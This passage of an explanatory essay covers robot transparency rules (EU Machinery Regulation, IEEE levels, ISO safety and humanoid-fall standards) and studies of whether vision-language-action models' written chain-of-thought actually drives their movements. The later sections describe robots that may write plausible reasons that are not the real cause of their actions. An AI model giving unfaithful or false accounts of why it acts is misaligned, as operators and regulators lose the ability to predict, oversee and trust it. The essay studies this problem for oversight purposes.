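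| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

At level 3, a user can ask about something the robot has already done, whereas the EU duty covers what it plans to do. At level 4, which is more useful for prediction, an older woman could ask the robot what it would do if she fell.

Level 1 for the public requires that people are unlikely to mistake the robot for anything but a machine, and that it identifies itself at the start of an interaction. Critics of human-like design want this too, and Winfield and colleagues quote the UK principle that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. In one of their invented cases, a robot teddy bear announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. This lets a child know the bear is a robot but doesn't help her predict whether it is about to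 crawl under her feet.

A hospital vacuum cleaner, another invented case, does more for bystanders. Its lights and sounds always show what it is doing. Its designers decide that it needn't answer "why" questions because it has only a few behaviours. This seems sensible, since a visitor who sees the cleaner turn towards her needs to know where it is going and can probably guess why.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches just level 1 for one group, so a robot with a suitable manual could comply while giving passers-by no information. For this reason, Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and that manufacturers should report a level for each group. They recommend using an ethical risk assessment to decide how high each level should be.

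### Stopping, falling and signalling

Safety standards can also protect people who don't know what a robot will do next. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. Under one method in that guidance, the robot slows or stops as someone approaches.

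Suppose a robot arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second while she walks towards it at 1.6. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to brake evenly to a halt. In that time she covers 0.8 metres, and the arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 while braking. The robot therefore has to start reacting when she is at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for errors in measuring her position.

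Under another method, the robot limits its force so that contact won't injure anyone. Both methods suit people who think a robot should put the best action first, because within these limits it can take its most efficient path without making that path easy to read. Readable movement could still make up for any lost efficiency, since a worker who can tell where the arm is going will cause fewer unnecessary stops.

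Stopping is much harder for a humanoid. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, a safety engineer warns that a humanoid that loses power can fall and crush somebody. The report describes models that weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). The Machinery Regulation normally requires a stopped machine to cut the power to its moving parts. It allows an exception where operation requires the power to stay on, and a robot standing on two legs will often need that exception.

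ISO is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1. According to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at a US automation trade association, ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries aim to publish the standard in about May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). Franklin said the industry found it hard to agree on what a humanoid was. ISO instead grouped industrial mobile robots that can fall over when they lose power, including four-legged robots and ones that balance on wheels.

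Under this standard, a humanoid is a heavy machine that has to keep its balance, whether or not it resembles a person. Critics of human-like design take a similar view, but the standard mainly addresses falls rather than the signals a robot gives. The two concerns can overlap. One German manufacturer says its humanoid will try to recover its balance and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself. People nearby could then predict where it would land, but only if they had been told how it falls.

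*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with less attention to standards or to ethical and social questions.

The working group HRI4Humanoids wants to standardise the signals humanoid robots use with people. Its survey, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, invites experts to contribute on distance, touch, gaze, pointing, gesture, voice and timing. The group hopes to produce common terms and technical specifications for each. It is looking for people who study how humans interact and how machines can produce human-like behaviour, so its work favours the advocates of human-like behaviour.

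How much such common signals helped people predict a robot would depend on what the specifications required them to indicate. A rule about how long a robot should hold eye contact would make robots alike but no easier to predict. If the rule instead required a robot to look only at what it was about to reach for, people could use its gaze to predict its next movement.

### Robots that write out a plan

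According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a "Why did you do that?" button would probably be fairly easy to build for a machine with a fixed set of responses but challenging for one that learns its ethics.

Many newer robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which learn from examples instead of following a list of rules. Developers take a model trained on vast amounts of internet text and images, then train it further on recorded demonstrations that pair what a robot observed with what it did. The basic version takes in the current camera image and an instruction and produces a movement.

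*Do What You Say* (2025) explains that these models often do badly at long tasks because errors build up and complicated instructions are hard to turn into movements. If each of 20 steps succeeds 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 54% of the time. Some developers therefore have the model write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it acts.

1. It receives a camera image and the instruction "clear the table".
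2. It writes that it should move the cup before the plate, because the cup is standing on the plate.
3. It writes that its next step is to move its hand left towards the cup.
4. It produces the numbers that move the arm, then looks again.

This seems to be just what the EU duty describes, since the robot has put into words what it will do and why. The difficulty is in how the model gets from the text to the movement. Let $o$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction, $c$ the written reasoning and $a$ the action. The model's probability of producing a particular text and action together is

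$$P(c, a \mid o, \ell) = P(c \mid o, \ell)\; P(a \mid o, \ell, c).$$

The last term shows that the model still has the image and the instruction when it chooses the action. It can use the written reasoning, but the formula doesn't require it to. It may have learned to move towards cups whenever it sees them, and also to write plausible sentences about them.

### Whether the written reason drives the movement

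Suppose a hospital robot writes that it will go left because the floor on the right is wet. A nurse dries the floor and expects the robot to go right next time. She will probably be correct if the wet floor was the real reason. But if the robot goes left because most of its training examples did, it will go left again, and she may have parked a trolley in its way.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) calls a robot's written reasoning *functional* if it improves the robot's performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produces the action. The paper finds that developers have mostly trained for functional reasoning. Writing about the floor might help a robot steer better, for example, even if what it wrote wasn't the reason it turned.

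Researchers who do consider faithfulness usually check whether a robot's movement broadly agrees with its text. *Do What You Say* calls the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap", and proposes checking for it while the robot is running. This would catch a robot that wrote "left" and went right, but not one that wrote "left" and went left out of habit, because its movement agreed with its text.

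*Fast ECoT* (2025) goes further by interrupting the reasoning. The researchers let a model finish all $N$ steps of its reasoning and recorded the final action $A$. They then forced it to act after only the first $i$ steps, which gave an action $A_i$, and measured the distance

$$\lVert A_i - A \rVert_1,$$

which adds up the differences between the two actions. If the full reasoning leads to a movement 3 centimetres left and 1 forward, and the interrupted model moves 1 centimetre right and 1 forward, the distance is 4. A large distance suggests that the action depended on the steps the model didn't get to write. A distance of zero means that those steps made no difference.

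On the LIBERO robot tasks, a faster way of generating the reasoning preserved most of the original model's faithfulness. A still faster version, which updates the text and the actions at different times, was generally less faithful, and the researchers think this timing mismatch was the reason. This matters for robots around people, who need the robot to react quickly and its reasons to be up to date.

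The score was also notably low when the model wrote no reasoning, meaning that the action it chose then was fairly close to the one it chose after writing out all its reasoning. The researchers suggest this is because they built on a model that had first learned to act without reasoning. Whatever the cause, an operator who read the reasoning would probably overestimate how much it affected the action.

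The test can make the text look more important than it is, because interrupting a model halfway through may itself disrupt the model and produce a large distance. Even if the text does influence the action, the reason stated in it could still be false. A more direct test would be to edit the text. If someone changes "cup" to "glass", a robot that acts on its text should reach for the glass.

### Whether a false reason would satisfy the law

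Section 1.1.6(g) requires communication to be comprehensible but doesn't explicitly require it to be true. A court might well decide that a made-up reason doesn't communicate why a robot is acting. The IEEE draft avoids this ambiguity by defining transparency as the transfer of "honest" information, which excludes false or deceptive explanations.

It is harder to test whether a robot's explanation is honest than whether it gives one. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that letting users ask "why" and "what if" would need techniques that weren't yet ready for use. Language models have since made such answers easy to produce, but not to verify. Winfield and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can make people overconfident in a model, so an unreliable explanation might leave an operator worse off than no explanation.

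A robot's account of "what it is going to do" is much easier to verify than its reasons. An inspector can compare a thousand announcements with the movements that followed, without looking inside the model. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) notes that knowing what a robot is doing, and how, can help people infer why. When nobody can confirm a robot's reasons, accurate announcements of its actions may be the best way to approach the EU's objective.

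A strict requirement to explain why a robot acted is easier to meet for Anderson and Anderson's robots, which choose by explicit principles and can cite them, and for Wortham's plain machines, which report what their control software has selected. It is hardest to meet for robots that learn their behaviour from people, because what they have learned may not be recorded anywhere as a reason.

The allowance for the state of the art could undo much of this advantage. A manufacturer that chose a large neural network could claim that nobody yet knows how to extract reliable reasons from one. A regulator could answer that simpler robots already give true reasons, and that the manufacturer could have built one. The Annex doesn't settle whether the state of the art means what is possible for any robot that could do the job, or only for the kind the manufacturer chose.
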